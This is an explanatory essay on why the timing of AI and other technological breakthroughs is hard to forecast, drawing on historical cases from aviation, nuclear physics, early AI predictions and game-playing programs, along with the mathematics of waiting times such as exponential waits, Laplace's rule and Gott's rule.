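# Why the Timing of AI Breakthroughs Is Hard to Forecast

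## Why knowing that an advance will come does not give its date

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict which new machines and methods people will develop, and when. In artificial intelligence (AI), the timing has proved hard to predict. Some advances followed one another within months, others took decades, and researchers close to the work have often misjudged how long the next advance would take. The difficulty is older than AI, and some of its best-known examples come from aviation and nuclear physics.

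A forecast about a technology may address whether it can be built, what it will be like, or when it will arrive. Astronomers who can show that an eclipse will happen can also give its date. But the laws of physics may plainly allow a machine while its date depends on obstacles nobody has met yet and on who pays for the work. *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the building of AI smarter than people, argues that scientists and engineers have been far better at judging whether a technology is feasible and what it will be like than at dating the breakthrough. Historical cases support the claim about dates, but the record on the other two questions is patchier than MIRI suggests.

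### Flight and the chain reaction

Wilbur Wright is the usual first example. According to MIRI, he told his brother Orville in 1901, two years before the brothers flew, that powered flight was fifty years away. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur himself admitted to the fifty-year prediction in a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. In a written account of the 1901 season, however, he recalled predicting that men would fly some day but not "within our lifetime". The thousand-year figure is Orville's later memory of the remark, according to *Not within a Thousand Years*, a web history that prints Wilbur's account.

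None of these accounts was written in 1901, and the Paris speech reads like a polished after-dinner story. Wilbur told his audience that the mistake had made him give up all prediction. Yet in January 1908 he still stood by a prediction that anyone working independently would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight (Wright, 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). His own two versions of the 1901 remark roughly agree, since he was thirty-four that summer and "not within our lifetime" and "fifty years" both mean a wait of several decades.

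Wilbur had reason to be pessimistic, because that summer's glider produced less lift than the brothers had calculated. They broke the distance record for gliding but still considered the season a failure. A little over two years later, on 17 December 1903, their powered machine made four flights. *The Beginning of Human Flight* reports that the longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. Wilbur had been right that people would fly, but he overestimated the wait by a factor of about twenty. Ten weeks before the flights, the *New York Times* ran an article suggesting that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years.

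Wilbur Wright also underestimated what the aeroplane would become, even after he had helped build it. In March 1909, 18 years before Charles Lindbergh flew from New York to Paris, Wilbur told an Illinois newspaper that no airship would ever make that flight, because no known motor could run for four days without stopping. Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future* reprints the passage.

The nuclear case is better documented. In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus, which releases more neutrons that strike other nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had the idea in 1933, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), and spent the next five years looking for an element in which it would work. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because, as he explained in the reminiscences printed in *The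 Intellectual Migration*, he could not make the process work. That same month, in Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium, which the Center for History of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* calls "a totally unanticipated phenomenon". Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his withdrawal by telegram.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay arguing that no clear signal will precede advanced AI, writes that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. The figure matches a conversation that Szilard remembered. Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, had dismissed the idea with "Nuts!", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him why, he said there was only a remote possibility that splitting uranium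 would release neutrons and so permit a chain reaction. Pressed for a number, he said ten per cent. Fermi is often presented as an expert who got it wrong, but he was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, not when one would be achieved. He also gave his estimate before anyone had made the decisive measurement, and things with a one-in-ten chance do happen. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons on 3 March 1939, after one afternoon's work.

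The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that in the spring of 1939 Fermi, Niels Bohr and the French group under Frédéric Joliot all believed nobody was likely to build an atomic bomb for many years, if ever. Weart adds that they were entirely right about the bomb they had in mind, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. A year later, two new ideas overturned their forecast. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain, worked out that one could isolate enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 for a bomb, and Louis Turner, at Princeton, pointed to the element now called plutonium.

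Szilard feared a bomb from the start, but he could not say when one would be built. He drafted the letter of 2 August 1939 that Albert Einstein signed to warn President Roosevelt. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) called a chain reaction in the immediate future "almost certain" and bombs "much less certain", gave no year for either, and thought the bombs might be too heavy to carry by air. Two weeks later, in *Memorandum of Leo Szilard*, Szilard (1939) left open whether the fast reaction that a bomb needs would work at all. By October he was more cautious even about the slow reaction. He wrote in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939) that nobody could forecast the success of a full-sized trial "with any degree of assurance", because nobody knew precisely enough how strongly carbon absorbs slow neutrons.

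Money also affected the timing. By Szilard's account, no American laboratory ran experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Even that summer, according to *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's account of the bomb project, nobody could yet tell whether a chain reaction could work. Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite settled the question on 2 December 1942, the date given in TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*. The first bomb test followed in 1945, six years after the letter, and the United States then dropped two bombs on Japan from aircraft.

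### Forecasts that ran out before the advance came

Others made the opposite error. In the letter where he stood by his five-year estimate, Wright made fun of three aviators working in France who had predicted two years earlier that someone there would surpass the brothers' feats within three months.

Fusion power, which would draw energy from joining light nuclei, is the proverbial example. As MIRI puts it, fusion has been "twenty years away" for the past fifty years. Nobody can score this saying properly, because it isn't a dated forecast by a named person. Still, anyone who believed it fifty years ago expected fusion at least thirty years too early, and anyone who renewed the estimate each decade still expected to wait another twenty years.

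The most quoted AI forecast is by Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work that a man can do. Many writers date the sentence to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down early AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, dates it to 1960. Simon went on to argue that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser finds it unclear whether he was forecasting human-level AI. That doubt is fair about who would end up doing which job, but Simon put no such limit on what machines could technically do, and twenty years later they were nowhere near doing all human work. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship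 within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the champion.

The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts show how a predicted date can move later as time passes. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, around 1994, give or take ten years. The two machines are not quite the same, but Good thought the first would lead straight to the second. His central date had moved from 1979 to 1994 in eleven years.

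One famous forecast from the period is best left out of the count. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found plain errors elsewhere in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In 1967 Minsky had published a prediction that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation". He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years.

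### Terms for waits and forecasts

Three terms make such cases easier to compare. A *breakthrough* is an advance that has a date and makes possible something that earlier methods could not do. The flights of 17 December 1903 qualify, but the gradual improvement of gliders before them does not. A *gap* is the time between one breakthrough and the next in the same field, or between posing a problem and solving it. The gap between the splitting of uranium and Fermi's chain reaction was four years. A *milestone* is a stated achievement that either has or has not happened by a given date. Simon named a milestone in his chess forecast, so anyone can see that it was wrong. His sentence about "any work" was less precise, which is partly why people still argue over what he meant.

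The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A reader who commented on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* illustrated a constant hazard rate with someone rolling a twenty-sided die until a one comes up. The average remaining wait is always twenty rolls, so an honest forecaster will give that answer even just before the roll that comes up one. The joke that fusion is always decades away is therefore not proof that forecasters are incompetent. In practice, the hazard rate need not stay constant, and it should rise when more people and money go into a problem.

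A forecaster's *80% interval* for an event runs from the date by which they think it has a 10% chance of happening to the date by which they think it has a 90% chance. In a survey at a 2011 conference on human-level machine intelligence, described in a 2013 MIRI article, the median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for an even chance and 2150 for a 90% chance, which makes the interval 122 years long. These figures leave out five people who thought that such AI might never come. Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, called *timeline forecasts*, are most useful as a spread of probability over years, since a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is.

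### Who makes the forecasts

Surveys of researchers go back to 1972, when Donald Michie polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty, and 42% in more than fifty. Even near the peak of early optimism, the typical specialist was much more cautious than Simon. Results also depend heavily on who responds, and several later surveys polled people at conferences on human-level AI or related subjects, who were disproportionately enthusiasts.

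*Superforecasters* are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, where they often beat specialists. They are skilled at handling probabilities and evidence, but few of them build AI. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from anyone and combine them. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability. The average forecast is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, but it can still change substantially from year to year. Metaculus's estimate for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*.

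The heads of AI companies also make forecasts. In 2024, for example, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted that systems resembling general AI would exist by around 2030. MIRI gives such statements little weight because a company can always hype its product.

### The claim and its rival

Yudkowsky concludes from the cases of Wright and Fermi that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the scientists closest to the work. More generally, he claims that forecasters often cannot tell a two-year wait from a twenty-year one. MIRI applies this claim to superintelligence, AI smarter than any human. The institute would not be surprised to see superintelligence in two or five years, would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away, and expects the uncertainty to last until it is imminent or already exists. MIRI also acknowledges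 that forecasts can err in both directions. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, came surprisingly early, while engineers have taken surprisingly long to fix the rare failures of self-driving cars.

Under this claim, forecasters can still give a range of dates, even a fairly confident one, but they cannot narrow it much before the advance happens. Anecdotes cannot establish this, because people choose which forecasts to retell. They repeat Wilbur Wright's remark because it was so wrong, and would have little reason to repeat a forecast of "about three years" that came true. A fair test needs lists of advances compiled without regard to how well anyone had foreseen them.

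The main rival view is that progress is smooth enough to date an advance by measuring the trend and extending it. The best early example is computer chess. In 1989 David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human champion. According to the 2013 MIRI article, thirteen named years from 1992 to 1995, twenty-eight named years from 1998 to 2056, one answered "never", and one picked 1997, the right year. But computer chess had by then improved steadily for two decades, and forecasters who simply extended that trend were almost exactly right. In today's AI the corresponding evidence is the *scaling laws*, measured regularities in how a model's performance improves as its size, training data and computation grow.

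The two camps disagree most about which advances a trend line can date. The article argues that a trend line can date an advance only if progress on the measure is regular enough to extend and a known level on that measure reliably means that the advance has arrived. Chess met both conditions, because the level a program had to reach was that of the human champion. The article knew of no measure that met both for human-level AI. MIRI later raised the same objection to scaling laws, arguing that however regular the curves are, saying which point on them corresponds to human-level intelligence is almost pure speculation.

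## The mathematics of waiting for a rare event

When no trend line can date an advance, a forecaster can still start from a *base rate*, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. Suppose breakthroughs in some field have come ten years apart on average. Even if the forecaster knows that average exactly, the mathematics of rare events gives a far wider range for the next breakthrough than the ten years, give or take a few, that most people would expect.

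### Waiting at a known, constant rate

Assume that the hazard rate stays at a constant value r. If the average gap is 10 years, r is 0.1 per year. To find the chance of waiting longer than t years, cut those years into n equal slices. When the slices are short, the chance of an arrival in any one of them is close to r × t/n, so the chance of getting through all n slices without an arrival is (1 − rt/n)^n. For a wait of 20 years, yearly slices give 0.9^20, which is 12.2%, and monthly slices give 13.4%. As the slices become shorter still, the answer settles at

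P(wait longer than t) = exp(−rt).

For 20 years this is exp(−2), or 13.5%. Statisticians call a wait of this kind exponential.

A forecaster who knows that the average gap is 10 years should therefore assign an 18% chance to an arrival within 2 years and a 14% chance to a wait of more than 20. The 80% interval for the wait runs from 1 year to 23. Half the waits end within 7 years, but a minority of very long ones raises the average to 10.

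A steady rate also produces a history that looks uneven. One gap between breakthroughs in twenty is shorter than about six months, and one in twenty is longer than thirty years. No breakthrough occurs in 37% of decades, and two or more occur in 26%. Someone writing the history of such a field could easily see a golden age in one decade and stagnation in the next, even though the chance of a breakthrough was the same every day.

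Exponential waits are *memoryless*, which means the remaining wait does not depend on how long one has already waited. If s years have passed without an arrival, the chance of waiting at least t more is exp(−r(s + t)) / exp(−rs) = exp(−rt), the same as at the start. In the example, after fifteen years without an arrival, the average remaining wait is still 10 years, and the 80% interval is still 1 to 23 years.

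The twenty-sided die has the same property. A forecaster who always predicts the same average wait can still be tested, because they can also give the chance of a breakthrough within the next two years. Over many forecasts, that chance should match how often breakthroughs came within two years.

The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that one arrival doesn't change the chance of the next. Many separate groups, each with a small and independent chance of success, come close to meeting both conditions. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) could not reject the hypothesis that the wait for a proof of a well-known conjecture follows an exponential distribution. But a breakthrough often supplies tools for the next one, and growing investment can raise the rate. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that when the rate varies,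 the area under the hazard curve up to time t replaces rt in the formula. If the rate in the example doubled after five years, the chance of waiting more than 20 years would drop from 14% to 3%.

### Estimating the rate from a few events

Forecasters rarely know the rate, and in a young field they may have only one or two events to estimate it from. The classic tool for short records is the *rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the early nineteenth century. Laplace imagined drawing black and white balls from an urn, putting each one back, without knowing what share were black. He assumed that every possible share was equally likely before the first draw. If S of the first N balls are black, the chance that the next is black is (S + 1)/(N + 2), so after N white balls in a row it is 1/(N + 2).

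Calendar time has no natural division into trials, so an estimate from Laplace's rule depends on how the forecaster divides it. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and finds a 52% chance. Their estimates differ because they started from different assumptions. Before looking at any record, the first had given a quiet decade a chance of one in two, and the second had given it one in eleven.

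Sevilla and Erdil repair the rule by changing the *prior*, the spread of probability that a forecaster holds before seeing the data. They want one that comes out the same whether one measures time in days or in decades. Only one prior does, and it gives each rate r a weight proportional to 1/r. It puts as much weight on rates between one event a year and one a decade as on rates between one a decade and one a century. The rest is routine. At a constant rate r, the chance of seeing n events in T years is proportional to r^n × exp(−rT). Multiplying by the prior leaves a weight of r^(n−1) × exp(−rT) on each rate, and averaging exp(−rt) over those weights gives

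P(wait longer than t) = (T/(T + t))^n.

In the table, every row has the same observed frequency, one event per ten years, but the amount of evidence behind it differs.

| What the forecaster knows | Arrival within 2 years | Wait beyond 20 years | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event in 10 years | 17% | 33% | 1 to 90 years |
| Five events in 50 years | 18% | 19% | 1 to 29 years |
| The exact rate | 18% | 14% | 1 to 23 years |

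Not knowing the rate barely changes the chance of an early arrival, but it makes very long waits more likely, because the true rate may be very low and the one recorded event may have been luck. With only one event, the formula gives no finite average wait, so medians and intervals are safer summaries. A longer record helps, but even an endless one would leave the spread shown in the bottom row, which is due entirely to chance.

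These figures also depend on how the forecaster chose the period T. If the clock starts at the first recorded event, that event was certain to be in the record and carries no information about the rate, so it does not count towards n. If the forecaster fixed the period in advance, Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one imaginary event, since the formula otherwise breaks down when n is zero. For one event in ten years, the extra event cuts the chance of waiting beyond 20 years from 33% to 11%, below the figure for a known rate. For five events in fifty years, it cuts the chance from 19% to 13%. Adding this event assumes that very low rates are unlikely, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that it misleads when there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also advise against using the formula to forecast much further ahead than the record goes back.

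Their worked example concerns earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. The three most recent, which all fell within about twelve years, imply a 62% chance of another between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. The fourteen since 1906 imply 56%. The short record gave nearly the same estimate as the long one, but nobody could have known that beforehand, and few research fields have had fourteen comparable breakthroughs to check a short record against.

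The plain rule of succession does worst at the start of a record. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay by Tom Davidson, notes that it gives any event an even chance of happening in its first year. The rule would have put the chance of nuclear war at 50% in 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons, and given London's Gherkin tower, new in 2003, the same chance of collapsing within a year. Davidson suggests taking the first-year chance from comparable cases, such as how often the two strongest powers have gone to war with each other, and adding a constant to the denominator to match. With a first-year chance of 1 in 50, ten years without the event bring the yearly chance down to about 1 in 60, where Laplace's rule would give 1 in 12.

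### When many steps make the total predictable

Some advances need a long series of steps, which can make their timing much easier to forecast. Suppose a project has ten steps that must be done one after another, and each is an exponential wait averaging one year. The project takes ten years on average, the same as the single breakthrough in the earlier example, but its 80% interval runs from 6 to 14 years instead of from 1 to 23. It has about a 0.5% chance of taking more than 20 years and about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finishing within 2.

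The range narrows because quick steps offset slow ones. The standard deviation of an exponential wait, a measure of its typical spread, equals its average, so a single wait averaging ten years has a standard deviation of 10 years. For independent steps, the squares of the standard deviations add up, so ten steps averaging one year each have a combined standard deviation of the square root of 10, or about 3.2 years. With k equal steps, the standard deviation divided by the average total wait is one over the square root of k.

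Averaging helps most with forecasts of routine work. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) gives the example of proofreading. A proofreader can estimate fairly well how long a page will take and very well how long a 100,000-word book will take, because the fast and slow pages average out.

Fast and slow steps cancel out only if their delays are independent. In research, one shortage of money or one mistaken theory can slow every step, so a slow first step suggests that the other nine will be slow too. If all ten steps share a single unknown rate, and the forecaster has seen only one comparable step, which took a year, then Sevilla and Erdil's scale-free prior gives a chance of (t/(t + 1))^10 of finishing all ten within t years. The 80% interval now runs from 4 to 94 years. The interval for the single breakthrough with one past event ended at 90 years,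 so dividing the project into steps has not lowered the upper end.

Cutting the work into even smaller steps would not help much, because averaging removes only the luck specific to each step. If everyone's estimate of the pace is wrong by a factor of two, the total is wrong by a factor of two, however many steps there are. Evidence about the shared pace does help. A forecaster who has watched five comparable steps take five years in total gets an interval of 5 to 22 years.

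The steps may also be very unequal. Cotton-Barratt notes that one sub-question can account for nearly all of a problem's difficulty, in which case settling the others brings the solution only slightly closer. If a research plan has nine easy steps and one that nobody knows how to take, its timing depends on the hard step. Such plans are common in research, and it would be misleading to report one as "nine out of ten complete" once the easy steps are done.

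### What a year without success teaches

If the hazard is constant and known, a year without success teaches nothing about the years ahead. It does teach something if the hazard falls or rises over time, and the lessons are opposite. One formula covers all these cases:

P(wait longer than t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. Statisticians call it the Weibull distribution. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) applies it to how long alien civilisations might last. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1. The rows of the next table all have an average wait of 10 years, measured from the start.

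| Hazard over time | 80% interval at the start | Arrival in the first 2 years | Arrival in the next 2 years, after 10 without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 3 weeks to 27 years | 47% | 13% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 1 to 23 years | 18% | 18% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 4 to 17 years | 3% | 29% |

Two forecasters can therefore watch the same ten years of failure, agree about the average wait, and still draw opposite conclusions, one that the problem is stubborn and the other that a solution is overdue. They disagree about the shape of the hazard, which is how the chance of a solution changes as the wait goes on, and both can have done their arithmetic correctly. A single wait provides almost no evidence about that shape.

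### Why long waits can foretell longer ones

The best-known argument for a falling hazard comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. According to Ord, Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondered how much longer it would stand. He had no reason to think he had come at a special moment in the wall's history, so there was an even chance that his visit fell in the middle half of its life, in which case it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. The wall fell twenty years later, and Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). In general, something that has lasted T years will last at least t more with probability T/(T + t).

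For a problem that has stayed open for ten years, Gott's rule gives an even chance that it will stay open at least ten more, and an 80% interval of 1 to 90 years for the remaining time. The same formula gives the waiting time for an event that has occurred once in ten years at an unknown rate, so the numbers are the same. The hazard after T years is 1/T, so it halves each time the problem's age doubles.

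A related idea is the *Lindy effect*, named after a New York deli in an anecdote about comedians' careers. Ord defines it as the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures ahead of them. The writer Nassim Taleb gives the example of a book that has been in print for forty years, which can be expected to stay in print for another forty. A forecaster who applies the effect to open problems expects one that has gone unsolved for forty years to stay unsolved for about forty more.

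Ord shows that the effect doesn't require things to grow more robust under stress, as they do in Taleb's explanation. For example, a radioactive atom of an unknown kind has the same chance of decaying each second, but the longer it survives, the less likely it is to be a short-lived kind, so an observer should expect it to last longer. Ord writes that "the change is in the observer". Something similar happens in a population, where the fragile members fail early and the sturdy ones remain. Old open problems have been sorted in this way, because people have already solved the easier problems posed in the same year.

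A quiet period lowers a forecaster's estimate less when the earlier record is longer. If n events occur in T years and none in the next t years, the estimated hazard is n/(T + t). After one event in 10 years, ten quiet years reduce the estimate from 10% a year to 5%. After five events in 50 years, the same ten quiet years reduce it from 10% to only 8.3%.

Gott has tested his rule on large samples, using a 95% range that runs from 1/39 to 39 times the present age. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports that 40 of the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows running on the day his 1993 paper appeared had since closed, all within the range. The rule held for 295 of the 313 heads of state and government in power that day and failed for 17, with one case undecided.

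These results are less impressive than they sound. Ord points out that someone who keeps guessing that a thing's remaining life equals its age will guess too low during the first half of its life and too high during the second. Half of the guesses will err in each direction for anything, even a human life, to which the Lindy effect does not apply. The rule is well calibrated by construction, but individual guesses can still be very wrong.

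The physicist Carlton Caves challenged Gott's rule with a bet, which he describes in *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008). In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves picked the six that were over ten years old and offered Gott 2:1 odds, at $1,000 a dog, that each would die before then. Gott declined, replying that the rule applies to a random dog and that the oldest in a sample are special by definition. All six dogs had died by 2008.

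Gott's reply is correct, but it makes the rule much less useful to a forecaster. Someone who asks about a particular open problem already knows its age and usually knows other things about it. Caves shows that the rule holds for something of known age only if one can identify no relevant time scale, such as the typical lifespan of dogs when the question is about a dog. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox baseball team, which had not won the World Series since 1917, and gave a 95% range that ended in the year 5077. His formula implied a 10% chance of a title by 2005. Giving each major-league club an equal chance every year implies 26%, and the team won in 2005. One title is weak evidence for preferring 26% to 10%, but the 26% estimate at least takes into account that about thirty clubs compete for the title each season.

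Gott would not use the rule at a wedding, because guests come specifically to see the start of a marriage. Forecasters of technology often face a milder form of this difficulty. People ask when a problem will be solved because something has just happened in the field, so they are not asking at a random time.

The Lindy effect has limits that matter for any field with growing investment. Ord finds that uncertainty about the size of the hazard produces the effect even when the hazard rises, provided it rises no faster than a power of time. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, and it fades in the long run if the forecaster is certain that the hazard rate is above some minimum.

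### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's essay replaces time with effort. He considers one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor or a machine superintelligence, whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. He treats each problem as having a threshold: people solve it once their total effort reaches that level, and not before. His rough test for deep ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. As a simple prior he spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of effort, between the lowest plausible difficulty x and the highest plausible difficulty y:

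P(solved by the time total effort reaches z) = log(z/x)/log(y/x).

Under this prior every doubling of total effort has the same chance of success, wherever in the range it comes.

Estimating dates from effort requires knowing how fast effort grows. Suppose the hardest plausible case would take a million times as much effort as the easiest, a range of six tenfold increases. Each of these then has a one-in-six chance of containing the threshold. If total effort starts at the bottom of the range and grows tenfold every five years, it will take 30 years to reach the top. Seen from the start, the breakthrough has a 3.3% chance of arriving in each of those years, and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 27 years.

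In this case, the expected remaining wait gets shorter with each year of failure. After 10 years without success, four of the six orders of magnitude remain, and the chance of success in the next five years is 25%. After 20 years, that chance is 50%. The hazard after s years without success is 1/(30 − s), which rises from 3.3% a year at the start to 5% after 10 years and 10% after 20.

This rise in the chance of success per year comes from growth in effort, which outweighs a falling chance per unit of effort. Cotton-Barratt calculates that after z units of effort without success, the chance that one more unit will solve the problem is 1/(z × ln(y/z)), which falls as z grows over most of the range. If people put in the same amount of effort each year, every doubling of the total would take twice as long as the one before, and long waits would again predict longer ones.

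A forecast of this kind is partly a forecast of budgets. If yearly spending in the example stopped growing after ten years, the next tenfold increase in total effort would take about 20 years instead of 5, and the one after that nearly 200. The hazard would fall even though nobody had learned anything discouraging about the problem.

The rise also depends on assuming an upper limit on difficulty, and near the end of the range this assumption accounts for most of the rise. Suppose the forecaster had reserved a 20% chance that the problem lies beyond the range or has no solution. After 25 years without success, the original model gives a 100% chance of a solution within the next five years. The amended model gives a 40% chance, and a 60% chance that no solution will come within the range.

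Cotton-Barratt compares his prior with the Pareto distribution, which drops the ceiling and makes the chance of success from one more unit of effort proportional to 1/z. MIRI's *New Paper* announced a 2013 analysis by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen that used this distribution for the time until people know how far off general AI is. If effort grows exponentially, the falling chance per unit and the growing number of units per year cancel exactly, so the hazard per year is constant and the wait is memoryless. A forecaster may therefore think a problem looks harder the more work it absorbs and still have no reason to change the expected remaining wait from one year to the next.

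Forecasters often know more than either prior assumes. Cotton-Barratt remarks that nobody expects an extra $100 spent on fusion today to solve it today, even though a smooth curve over effort gives that outcome a small chance. Some tasks include a large routine part and so cannot be finished early, while others have a slow but certain method that limits how long they can take. Effort can also be measured in several ways. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, for instance, measures attempts in terms of researchers and computing power as well as years.

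A failed attempt may mean either that the approach was wrong or that the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models this ambiguity. A solver can spend resources to think up new approaches, each of which is either valid or flawed, but doesn't know which are valid or how hard the problem is. Only work on a valid approach can succeed, and it does so at a constant rate, which is higher if the problem is easy.

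In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a success rate of 2 per unit of time, or hard, with a rate of 1. The expected rate of success, or hazard, starts at 1.1 and drops to 0.5 by the time the solver should set the first approach aside. Switching to a second approach raises it to 1.05, and a third, if the second also fails, would start at 0.98. The hazard falls while an approach stalls and jumps when someone finds another, as it did for the atomic bomb once physicists thought of using uranium-235 and plutonium.

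Failure on a second approach can make the first worth trying again. It gives the solver more reason to think that the problem is hard, and so less reason to blame the first approach for failing. Wu proves that the best policy is then to work on both. A solver who knew the difficulty from the start would never return to an abandoned approach.

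## How long the gaps lasted in chess, Go and other games

Games are the clearest record of gaps in AI because their rules hardly change, each match has a date and a winner, and programmers have worked on some of them for more than half a century. The table lists eight games in order of when a program first won a match against a top human player.

| Game | First serious program | Strong amateur play | First win over a top player | Gap since the previous win | From beginner to top human level |
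|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1974 | 1979 | July 1979 | – | not measured |
| Checkers | 1951 | 1962 | August 1994 | 15 years | about 38 years |
| Chess | 1957 | about 1980 | May 1997 | 3 years | about 49 years |
| Go | 1968 | about 2012 | March 2016 | 19 years | over 30 years |
| Poker (two players, no betting limit) | 1970s | about 2000 | January 2017 | 1 year | not measured |
| StarCraft II | 1998, for the original StarCraft | no firm date | December 2018 | 2 years | about 20 years |
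| Stratego | no firm date | by 2022 | 2025 | 7 years | not measured |
| Diplomacy | 1980s | 2022 | none recorded | – | not measured |

### What the dates mean

Some of these dates are much firmer than others, and the backgammon date is the least firm. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) describes how Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa, the new world champion, by seven points to one in Monte Carlo. It was the first program to beat a reigning world champion at a recognised game of skill. Yet Berliner thought Villa was the better player. Villa made no serious errors, while the program made at least eight doubtful or bad plays and had luckier dice rolls. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would have about a one-in-three chance of winning so short a match against a world-class opponent. At those odds, a program would have about a 70% chance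 of winning at least one of three matches, so the date of the first win depended heavily on when somebody arranged a match.

Backgammon programs caught up with the best humans about fifteen years later. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that learned by playing against itself, using a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections change in strength during training. In late 1991 the first version lost 13 points over 51 games against world-class players. The second lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and the third lost a 40-game session by one point. The average loss had fallen from about 0.25 points per game to 0.025. Bill Robertie, the former world champion who played that last session, estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game.

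In checkers, the date when a program took the world title depended on the health of one man, Marion Tinsley. He lost only five games between 1950 and 1992. In a title match that year, he lost two games to the program Chinook but won four and kept the title. In the 1994 rematch, he withdrew because of illness after six draws, and the title passed to Chinook, which never won a match against him over the board. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) treats Chinook as close to the best human by then, but warns that its sources for the game's history disagree.

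The famous date for computers overtaking humans at chess is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, three draws and a loss, after losing to him in 1996. Six games are too few to show which player was stronger. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore uses 2006 instead, when the program Rybka reached a higher rating than any human has ever held.

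In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against the professional Grzegorz Komincz at StarCraft II, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time. But Komincz had finished only about thirteenth in that year's main competition. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees with complaints that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, AlphaStar later placed within the top 0.15% of some 90,000 European players. That put it among the top 135 or so, the very best of whom could still beat it.

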